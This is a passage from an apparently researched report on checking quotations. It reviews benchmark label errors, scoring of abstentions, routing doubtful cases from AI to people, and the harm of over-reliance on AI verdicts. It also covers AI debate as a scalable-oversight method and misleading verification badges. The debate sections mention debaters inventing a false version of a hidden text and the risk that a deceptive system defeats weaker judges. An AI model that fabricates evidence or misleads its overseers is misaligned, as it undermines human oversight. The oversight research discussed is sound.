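Label errors are common in published tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks in which a model has to decide whether a document supports a statement. Human annotators inspected the 344 examples where at least one of four models contradicted the label and three AI judges approved of its reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 52% at first, and many examples were reviewed again. In the end, the label was wrong in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model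 was wrong in 68.

So at least 6.7% of all the labels were wrong, and another 9.1% of the examples had no clear answer. A verifier that was right 95% of the time would score 89% against labels with a 6.7% error rate, if its errors were independent of the label errors. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a specialised model, improved its score from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second place to fifth among nine models because other models gained more.

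These corrections have the same weakness as the NewsBench review. People checked only labels that conflicted with a model's answer, so a wrong label that matched all four models' answers would have stayed in the test. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking to limit the bias, but other models may make similar errors.

When nobody has a perfect reference, it helps to say so in the results. For laboratory tests, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "agreement" with the reference in such cases instead of using terms that imply the truth is known. A quotation study could likewise report how often a verifier agreed when the checkers said "false" and when they said "correct".

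### How the share of false quotations changes a verdict's value

Even with perfect labels, the value of a verdict depends on the base rate of false quotations, as it did with scholarly references. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of false quotations and passes 95% of correct ones. The table shows the results when it checks 1,000 quotations.

| False quotations | Flagged quotations that are really false | Passed quotations that are false |
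|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 18 of 67 (27%) | 2 of 933 (0.2%) |
| 170 (17%) | 153 of 195 (78%) | 17 of 805 (2%) |
| 300 (30%) | 270 of 305 (89%) | 30 of 695 (4%) |

In the first row, which might describe a publisher with careful writers, the verifier also flags 49 of the 980 correct quotations. In the last row, a flag is almost always right, but about one in 23 of the quotations the verifier passes is false. An editor could safely skip rechecking passed quotations in the first case, but might not want to in the last.

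The middle row roughly matches Baethge and Jergas's estimate that 16.9% of references in medical writing misreport their source. That figure also depends on how people count, and it falls to 8.0% if only major errors are included. Their earlier review estimated 25.4%, which *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) still cites. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated it to allow for authors citing the same reference several times, the older studies gave 17.0%. There seems to be no comparable estimate for quotations of people's exact words in published writing.

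Label errors distort a verifier's measured performance more when false quotations are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 quotations are false and 1% of the labels are wrong. About 10 of the 980 correct quotations will be labeled "false", along with about 20 that really are false. A perfect verifier would pass the 10 correct ones and appear to have caught only two-thirds of the false quotations. Researchers who use a realistic share of false quotations therefore need extremely accurate labels, and many add extra false items instead.

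Wilde and colleagues took the second approach, which is why a fifth of the claims in their test set were false. When they then ran the judge on about 12,500 answers, it marked only 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims and 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's as false. These rates don't fit the test results, because a judge that wrongly rejected 27% of true claims would have marked about a quarter of all the claims false. The true claims in the test set were probably much harder than typical ones, so the 27% is a poor guide to how the judge behaves on ordinary answers. A quotation test full of disputed sayings would have the same problem.

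### Scoring "can't tell"

Some quotations have no clear answer, and studies deal with undecidable items in different ways.

| Study | What happens to an item nobody can settle |
|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues | Raters mark it true |
| Allen and colleagues | "Can't tell" counts as not true |
| *CiteAudit* | A reference with no matching record counts as hallucinated |
| Seo and colleagues | They move ambiguous items to a separate set |
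| *R2VC* | The fact-checking system may abstain |

*CiteAudit* (2026) tests whether scholarly references exist. Its rule makes more sense for papers than it would for quotations. A verifier's answer of "not found" could be right under one study's rules and wrong under another's, given the same evidence.

A verifier can be right or wrong to abstain. *R2VC* (2026), which covers factual claims, separates cases where the evidence doesn't justify a firm verdict from cases where the system had the right answer but was too unsure to give it. Scoring abstentions properly requires reference labels that include "undecidable", because without that label a verifier can score higher by guessing than by correctly abstaining.

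Suppose that the verifier from the table now abstains when it finds no record of a quotation but nothing to contradict it either. Among the 1,000 quotations with 20 false ones, it withdraws 35 of its 49 false alarms and 6 of its 18 correct flags. It still makes 26 flags, and 12 of them (46%) are right, up from 27%. Its recall depends on how the researcher counts the six false quotations on which it abstained:

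- 60% if they count as misses (12 of 20)
- 86% if the researcher leaves them out (12 of 14)
- 90% if they count as caught, because a person will look at them (18 of 20)

A better method is to assign a penalty to each outcome, such as 10 points for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for an abstention. If p is the probability that a quotation is false, the expected penalty is 10p for passing it and 5(1 − p) for rejecting it. Abstaining has the lowest expected penalty when both are above 1, which is when p is between 10% and 80%.

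In the example, abstaining cuts the total penalty from 265 points to 131. If 30% of quotations were false and the pattern of abstentions stayed the same, the penalty would fall only from 475 to 465, because the verifier would also withhold 90 correct flags. The penalties are invented, and a newspaper might set a much higher one for a miss, but a verifier's rule for abstaining has to suit the base rate of false quotations. The penalty for an abstention also depends on what happens next, such as whether the item goes to a person.

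### The missing test for quotations

No published benchmark seems to cover every step of checking a quotation: naming the speaker, finding the source, comparing the words and judging how the quotation is used. Existing tests each cover part of this. AttriBench tests whether models can recall the author, and the Tow Center tested whether search tools could find the article an excerpt came from. Zhang and colleagues measured exact wording and support together, but for medical guidelines the models already had. Song and colleagues compared headlines only with their own articles.

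Many tests also leave out exact quotations. Seo and colleagues removed statements that closely copied the source because they were too easy to check, and Song and colleagues ignored headline quotes that were identical to one in the article. Leaving these out is reasonable if the aim is to test judgments about meaning. But in real use a verifier will have to check many exact quotations, and it could still fail on one by searching the wrong edition or missing the source altogether.

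Multiplying the scores from the separate tests doesn't reliably give a verifier's overall accuracy. If a verifier got each of the four steps right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right for 81% of quotations. In practice, finding the source can correct a wrong guess about the speaker, while a wrong source can cause errors in both later steps. The true figure could be higher or lower than 81%, and only a test of the whole process would show which.

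A test of an AI verifier would need several kinds of false quotation, including real words credited to the wrong speaker and exact words used misleadingly. Human checkers would have to search for the sources separately, without seeing one another's verdicts or the AI's. When they judge whether a quotation is used misleadingly, the test should keep each checker's verdict instead of combining them into one label, so that a verifier isn't marked wrong because its verdict on Carson's column matches PolitiFact's rather than Snopes's. If 2% of published quotations were false, checkers would have to go through about 5,000 to find 100. The researchers would probably have to add false ones, and then publish the miss and false alarm rates separately so that users could apply them to the share of false quotations in their own material.

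## Using AI and people together to check claims

When an AI verifier abstains, passing the case to a person helps only if people do better than the AI on such cases and the AI's output doesn't lead them into the same mistakes. Researchers have tested both conditions with factual claims and questions about stories. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether a named person had said certain words, so most of the results apply to quotations only by inference. The exceptions are the experiments in which debaters used quotations as evidence.

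### Sending doubtful cases to people

In the most detailed test, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the reference label for each sentence, though these verdicts can be wrong in the same ways as other human labels.

The AI verifier was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected passages as evidence, explained its reasoning and judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

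The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They could search the web but had no special training in fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote on each sentence 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, with no explanation for the difference.

People did better where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Confidence routing uses the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest:

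| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI alone: correct | With routing: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 (AI) |
| 62% or less | 280 | 169 | 200 (people) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain in accuracy is

gain = f(h − a),

where f is the share of cases that go to people, and h and a are the human and AI accuracy on those cases. Here it is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points. Sending more cases to people doesn't always help. Once the cut-off rose above about 74%, routing no longer beat the AI alone, because people were then overruling it on sentences it usually got right.

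Routing also misses many errors. The AI was wrong on 236 sentences, and its confidence was above the cut-off on about 125 of them, so no person would have checked those. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Popular misattributions of quotations may often escape review in the same way. If most web pages credit Einstein with the line about counting, most of a verifier's 50 runs could agree on the wrong name.

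The 89.3% figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored. The method also needs a verifier that is more accurate when it is more confident, as this one was.

### What to show the person

Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI's searches could still help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They had ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rate those sentences. One group saw none of the AI's output. The others saw different parts of it, such as its search results, its evidence (word-for-word passages from web pages, with links), its reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence.

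The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.

| What the raters saw | All 280 | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

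Only search results with evidence clearly helped people do better than they did alone. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped a lot when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than they would have alone. This is over-reliance, which means following an AI's wrong advice when one would have judged better without it.

Whether the full output helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If q is the AI's accuracy, the figures in the table give

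change in human accuracy = 14.7q − 16.5(1 − q) percentage points.

The gain is positive when q is above 53%. On the doubtful sentences q was 60.5%, so the gain was only about 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. If the same effects held for all 1,918 sentences, the gain would be about 11 points. An assistant can look very useful in a test of mostly easy cases, where people could score well by copying it. Across the full set, people with help beat people without it but didn't beat the AI.

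Over-reliance on the AI was hard to prevent, even though the raters had read several warnings that its output could be misleading. The researchers offered some groups double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

Showing people evidence without a verdict may work better because they have to reach their own conclusion. The AI may also find a useful passage but misread it, in which case showing only the passage keeps the useful part. However, people took longer per sentence with every form of help than with none.

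Jain and colleagues then opened the evidence version to everyone who had taken part so far, to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. By the same formula, that adds 3.5 points to the AI's score, and the researchers report a total of 91.3%.

Some of the two-point gain over the earlier 89.3% may come from practice rather than the evidence. The 89.3% came from the first wave of raters, and many of those in the evidence test had practised since then. The researchers didn't test a group without help at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

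A later wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individuals working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing doubtful sentences to them gave an accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, which is no real difference. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence were less accurate on the 280 sentences than raters who worked alone (70.0% against 74.1%).

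Routing therefore helped with both new and practised raters, while evidence clearly helped only the less practised ones. Experienced fact-checkers may gain little from passages selected by an AI, at least on claims they can settle with ordinary web searches.

These results also depend on which AI is used. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and untrained people would probably do better than a current one in fewer cases. In the wider test mentioned earlier, simply combining human and AI answers gained 0.4 points over AI alone, which suggests how small the benefit can become.

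### Debates about a hidden text

A person could also judge an argument between AI systems instead of reading one system's output. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In a consultancy, researchers assign a single AI an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Supporters of debate expect a false answer to be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

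The early experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word.

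Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and the quotation checker described earlier, which marks whether a quotation matches the story exactly. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used a similar system and told its AI judges that text with only quotation marks around it also counted as unverified.

Khan and colleagues point out that because the judges couldn't look anything up, a debater could, without a checker like this, invent a version of the story in which its own answer was correct. With the checker, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. In the experiment with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

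True quotations can still mislead, as Khan and colleagues' work showed earlier, and the same thing happened with human debaters. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges did better after debates, even though the two sides together revealed only 3.5% of the story through quotations, compared with an average of 5.8% for consultants.

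An opponent can supply what the other side leaves out. In the earlier example of the mayor and the library, one AI could quote "we will have to cut opening hours", and the other could reply with "If the state withdraws its grant". The checker would mark both quotes as verified, but the judge would learn about the condition only from the second quote.

This works only if the opponent finds the right passage. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates between people, the debater with the correct answer had not used important evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of error in their debates was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the AI had chosen poor quotations.

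They also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Judges then became more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies. This is one of the better arguments for using debate for oversight, since future systems will probably be more persuasive. But the judges could rely on verified quotations throughout, and all the models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so the result may not hold for a deceptive system.

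### Debates about claims people already have views on

Someone checking a quotation often already has an opinion about the speaker. Two more recent studies tested debate with judges who already held beliefs about the subject.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 and 68 human judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it, but with a single AI consultant it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

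The consultancy results show how easily one persuasive AI can mislead people. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer afterwards. Among judges with mainstream views, 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

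The 16-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final score of 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the final score isn't clearly better than guessing. In another group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read a debate and before they discussed it with others. That increase wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

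The same debates helped AI judges much less. Carro and colleagues chose these judges because they were weaker than the debaters on standard tests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject, its average accuracy hardly changed after the debate.

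Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Most of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so debate gave them less new information than it gave the people. In the hidden-story experiments, AI judges couldn't have had the answer beforehand, and debate helped them a lot.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters what they were. The two studies used different models, claims and instructions, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the difference. Until that is known, it would be risky to let a weaker AI judge debates about quotations without human checks.

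Jain and colleagues tested a form of debate in one of their ten groups, and it didn't help. Raters saw two complete AI fact-checks of each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people working alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the score was clearly below the 73.3% for people shown search results and evidence.

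The studies differ in what the judge could look up, how the two sides argued and what the researchers compared debate with:

| Study | What the judge could consult | Form of the debate | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | People argued until the judge stopped them | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | AIs argued for three rounds | 88% | 78% with a consultant |
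| Rahman and colleagues | Own knowledge and the AIs' citations | AIs argued for three rounds and answered questions | 70.1% | 60.0% with a consultant |
| Carro and colleagues | Own knowledge | AIs argued for three short turns | 57.6% | 48.8% with a consultant |
| Jain and colleagues | The web | An AI wrote one long fact-check for each side | 64.9% | 67.3% with no AI help |

The comparison in the last column matters most. A consultant that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, since people may do better by ignoring it. Jain and colleagues instead compared debate with people who could search the web themselves, which is a harder test and closer to how an editor would check a quotation.

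Their debate was also weaker because neither side replied to the other, so nobody pointed out flaws in the arguments, and the AI had no training in arguing for both answers. Raters also had to read twice as much text as with the next longest form of help. Their accuracy hardly changed whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored it. A better debate might still work, but the result suggests that two long arguments are a poor substitute for the relevant passage when people can read the source themselves.

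According to Carro and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* similarly found that debate gave AI judges little advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no hidden information.

Judges' confidence can help decide which verdicts to accept. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern at lower accuracy. When they combined the separate verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added no further improvement, so for a disputed quotation it may be better to collect several independent verdicts than to have people discuss it.

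### Checking an answer one has already seen

A consultant who is wrong half the time is also unlike a real assistant, which is usually right. People who know an assistant is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, named for the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In the second experiment, they told participants that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

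The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants would know the answers. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it every time.

Half of these people first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they were less inclined to move towards the AI's answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned to test that, so the finding needs repeating.

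In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. After the search, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even when they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues think that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer. This is plausible, since a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. But the web pages may have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which could have made even careful, unbiased people more confident. A larger group researching the same questions without seeing the AI's answer would help separate the two explanations.

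The researchers also tested ten people without AI, who averaged 73%, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored below 60%. With so few people, these results show little beyond how much individuals vary.

Half of the main group also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They scored 73%, while the other half scored 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so the list may have led people to pursue unhelpful lines of research.

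Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the first sandwiching experiment, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people alone. On the exam questions, people were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Participants using the chatbot may have done well by answering what they knew and accepting its answers for the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, but it isn't a way to find the AI's mistakes.

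The same bias could easily affect quotation checks, although the experiments didn't test this. Suppose an AI tells an editor that Plato wrote "Only the dead have seen the end of war" and that MacArthur quoted it to the West Point cadets in 1962. The editor looks up the speech and finds the line there, credited to Plato. The AI was right about the speech, but that is almost no evidence that Plato wrote the line. An editor reassured by it would be making the mistake that Recchia and colleagues describe.

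### Designing a joint check for quotations

Debaters in the experiments used real quotations from a text, so two findings apply fairly directly to quotations. A program can show a judge whether the quoted words are in the source, but true quotations can still mislead a judge who sees only what one side has selected. The evidence comes from short science fiction stories, though the problem isn't specific to fiction.

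Confidence routing means having people check the cases where an AI verifier's confidence is low. It is reasonable to infer that this should work for quotations if the verifier's confidence tracks its accuracy and people do better on those cases. There is some evidence for the first condition, because Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy when it identified who wrote anonymous texts. The second is uncertain. People may be better at recognising irony or an unfairly cut quotation, but they have no obvious advantage when the source is in an archive that neither they nor the AI can search.

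Showing evidence before any verdict also seems sensible. With a quotation, the evidence may be a single passage, which is quicker to read than a page of search results. An editor could read the passage with its surrounding text, write down a verdict and only then see the AI's. This might not improve the result, since the practised raters gained nothing from evidence, but it would avoid the kind of help that did the most damage.

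The method has a gap when the quotation is fabricated, because there is no passage to show. If the verifier reports only "not found", the editor has a verdict but no evidence, which makes over-reliance more likely. Showing the closest passage it found, along with the search record recommended earlier, would give the editor evidence to judge.

Debate seems most useful for judging how someone has used a quotation, since each side can quote a different part of the same source. For the Keynes sentence, one AI could quote the discussion of the quantity theory and the other could quote passages where Keynes seems to prefer the present to the future, so a reader would see the evidence for both interpretations. But researchers would have trouble scoring the debate because there is no agreed answer.

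## What verification labels tell readers and what platforms gain from them

An editor who uses a verifier can ask to see the passage it found, but most readers see only a verification label. This is a mark, such as a tick, a badge or the word "false", showing that somebody has checked an item, a source or an account. Readers often assume the check established more than it did, and the companies that issue labels can profit from checking less than readers think.

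### What a label certifies

Suppose a minister posts a video of a speech in which she attributes "not everything that counts can be counted" to Einstein. Einstein probably never said it, but the post could still correctly carry every label in this table.

| What somebody checked | What the label shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The account's identity | The minister or her staff run the account | Whether her posts are accurate |
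| The file's origin | The video hasn't changed since a broadcaster signed it | Whether the words in it are true |
| The citation's existence | The book she names in the post is a real book | Whether the line is in it |
| A claim's truth | She gave this speech on Monday | Whether Einstein said the line |

Even "verified quotation" would be ambiguous here, because it could mean that the minister spoke the words or that Einstein did. A label on a quotation needs to state which claim was verified.

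The best evidence that readers misread labels concerns account badges. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) asked 299 survey respondents what different platforms require before giving an account a badge.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought a badge on social media in general required proof of identity. Twitter had by then stopped asking for proof and started selling its badge, but 51.5% thought Twitter still required proof of identity, while 56.9% knew it required payment. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% knew the badge was for sale and still believed it required proof of identity.

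Mistakes about who runs an account matter for quotations because a post can be the primary record of what someone said. A reporter who finds a statement on an impostor's badged account may take the badge as proof of who wrote it and not check further.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels also change how people see unlabeled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using news headlines, not quotations. They proposed that if a site puts warnings on false headlines, readers may assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check.

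This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose that a share p of headlines are true, that fact-checkers examine a share c of them at random, and that they label the false ones without making mistakes. Then the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

p / (1 − c(1 − p)).

If half of a site's headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine 75% of all headlines and label the false ones, an unlabelled headline has an 80% chance of being true. If they examine only 5%, the chance is 51%, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a headline is true. Readers who think a site checks far more than it does will trust its unlabelled headlines too much.

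In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half of the participants saw no labels. The others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average for false headlines that this group saw without a warning rose to 0.229. Both changes are small, perhaps because many people overlooked the label. But when the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that someone had checked the headline and found it true.

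In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Three-quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp.

| Headline | Would share, with no labels in use | Would share, with "FALSE" stamps in use |
|---|---|---|
| False and stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False but not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True and not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

If w is the share of false headlines that get a stamp, these figures imply that

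change in sharing of false headlines = 6.4(1 − w) − 13.7w percentage points.

With w at 75%, the stamps reduce sharing by about 9 points. With w below about 32%, they would increase sharing if the two effects stayed the same size. The effects might change, however, because readers who knew that few headlines had been checked should infer less from a missing stamp. Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked, which social networks don't tell their users and could not truthfully say.

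A third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, so a headline with no stamp was clearly unchecked. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people in this group were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no labels. The second experiment reproduced the effect and found a remedy, but the same research team ran it, again with American online participants, and measured only hypothetical sharing.

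A site that labels some quotations "misattributed" could make the others look genuine. It could avoid this by also labeling the quotations it has confirmed and stating that it has not checked the unlabeled ones. This takes more work because the site must publish verdicts on correct quotations too. Any misattribution that its check missed would also be labeled as confirmed.

### Why an issuer may prefer a weak check

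Trusted labels attract users, and some people will pay to have one, but the checks behind them take staff time or computing. Issuers are also more likely to hear about wrongful rejections than wrongful approvals. Authors who find "false" on a genuine quotation will usually complain, while readers who believe a false quotation with a tick on it may never find out. An issuer that wants fewer complaints can therefore loosen its check, and the extra false quotations it approves will cause it little trouble. If authors pay for the label, the issuer also loses a customer with every rejection.

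Weak checks can attract dubious applicants, because a dubious shop may gain a lot from a trust seal on its website, while a well-known bank gains little. Suppose that dubious sites apply k times as often as sound ones and that every sound site passes. The check must then reject more than 1 − 1/k of the dubious applicants before sites with the seal are any safer than average. If dubious sites apply three times as often and the check rejects 60% of them, sites with the seal are still riskier than average.

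This seems to have happened with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* uses safety ratings of more than 500,000 popular websites from a service called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

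TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of this finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither figure shows how many bad sites passed. TRUSTe also said, more convincingly, that its standards concerned privacy and informed choice. A site could follow its privacy policy and still do badly on SiteAdvisor's broader ratings, but a shopper who saw the seal might not have made that distinction. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

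Seals don't have to fail this way. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compares TRUSTe's results with those of BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements. The comparison suggests that the strictness of the check matters, although other differences between the two companies could also explain the results.

### The case against X's blue checkmark

Twitter introduced its blue badge in 2009 to deal with celebrity impersonation, and confirmed who was behind an account before granting it. In November 2022, under its new owner, Elon Musk, it began selling the badge to subscribers. Musk called the old arrangement a "lords & peasants system". The company, now called X, says it also wanted to reduce the number of fake accounts.

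The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X's paid badge broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which forbids designs that deceive users. X had kept the badge's appearance and the words "This account is verified" but replaced the check behind them. Subscribers needed a confirmed phone number, a means of payment and no detected signs of impersonation. The Commission calculated from X's staffing figures that reviewers spent on average no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each account. Accounts with invented identities could also get the badge, including one called EcomDonaldDuck.

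X acknowledged in its own risk assessment that some users could mistakenly think the badge meant it had verified subscribers' identities, but it told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the badge. The explanation of what the badge meant was three clicks away from the timeline.

The Commission also described X's financial interest. Subscriptions bring in revenue, and the badge's old reputation makes them more attractive. X also shows subscribers' replies more prominently, so buyers get an audience along with the appearance of having been checked. Charging makes mass spam more expensive, as a former Twitter employee told the Commission, but eight dollars is trivial for a government running a manipulation campaign. A platform can sell badges and still check identity properly, as Meta does by requiring government photo ID on Facebook and Instagram.

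X objected that press coverage and its own announcements had made the change widely known. It argued that every verification system makes mistakes, that the law doesn't oblige platforms to authenticate users, and that the Commission had not tested whether average European users were deceived. It also criticised the survey of 299 people as small, American and conducted too close to the badge's relaunch.

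The Commission answered that most of the coverage was in English and that X has more than 100 million users in the EU. It thought the case was clear enough that it did not need its own survey. That may suffice legally, but it is still unknown how many Europeans misunderstand the badge. X could have measured this more easily than anyone else but chose not to. X also warned that companies will put less in their risk reports if regulators use those reports against them, an objection that deserves attention from anyone designing such rules.

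The €120 million fine reported in Bellissens (2026), *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, also covers breaches concerning X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X has appealed to the EU's General Court, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026, one by Musk himself.

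Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reports that X proposed changes to the badge in March. In the European Economic Area, X now calls badge holders "Premium" users instead of "verified" ones. On its help page, X says the badge doesn't mean it has checked anyone's ID, and adds, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." In July the Commission accepted an X action plan, but its announcement covers advertising and researchers' data, not the badge.

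The new name removes a false word, though people may still recognise the old tick. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, complained in July that X had changed the badge's meaning without changing its appearance, and that scammers use it to promote investment schemes. BEUC mentions subscriptions from $3 a month, but according to X's own list, the cheapest tier includes more prominent replies but not the badge. Only a new survey could show whether the renaming has helped.

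### Community Notes and AI writers

X also uses a label that includes an explanation. This label, called a Community Note, is a short text under a post, usually with a link to a source. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X shows a note widely only if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. The label therefore shows that raters approved the note, which is evidence that the note is accurate but doesn't guarantee it.

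Contributors to X's Community Notes can now build AI programs that draft notes, but people still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the notes that readers see. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X added in February 2026. X's chatbot, Grok, writes a draft, and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

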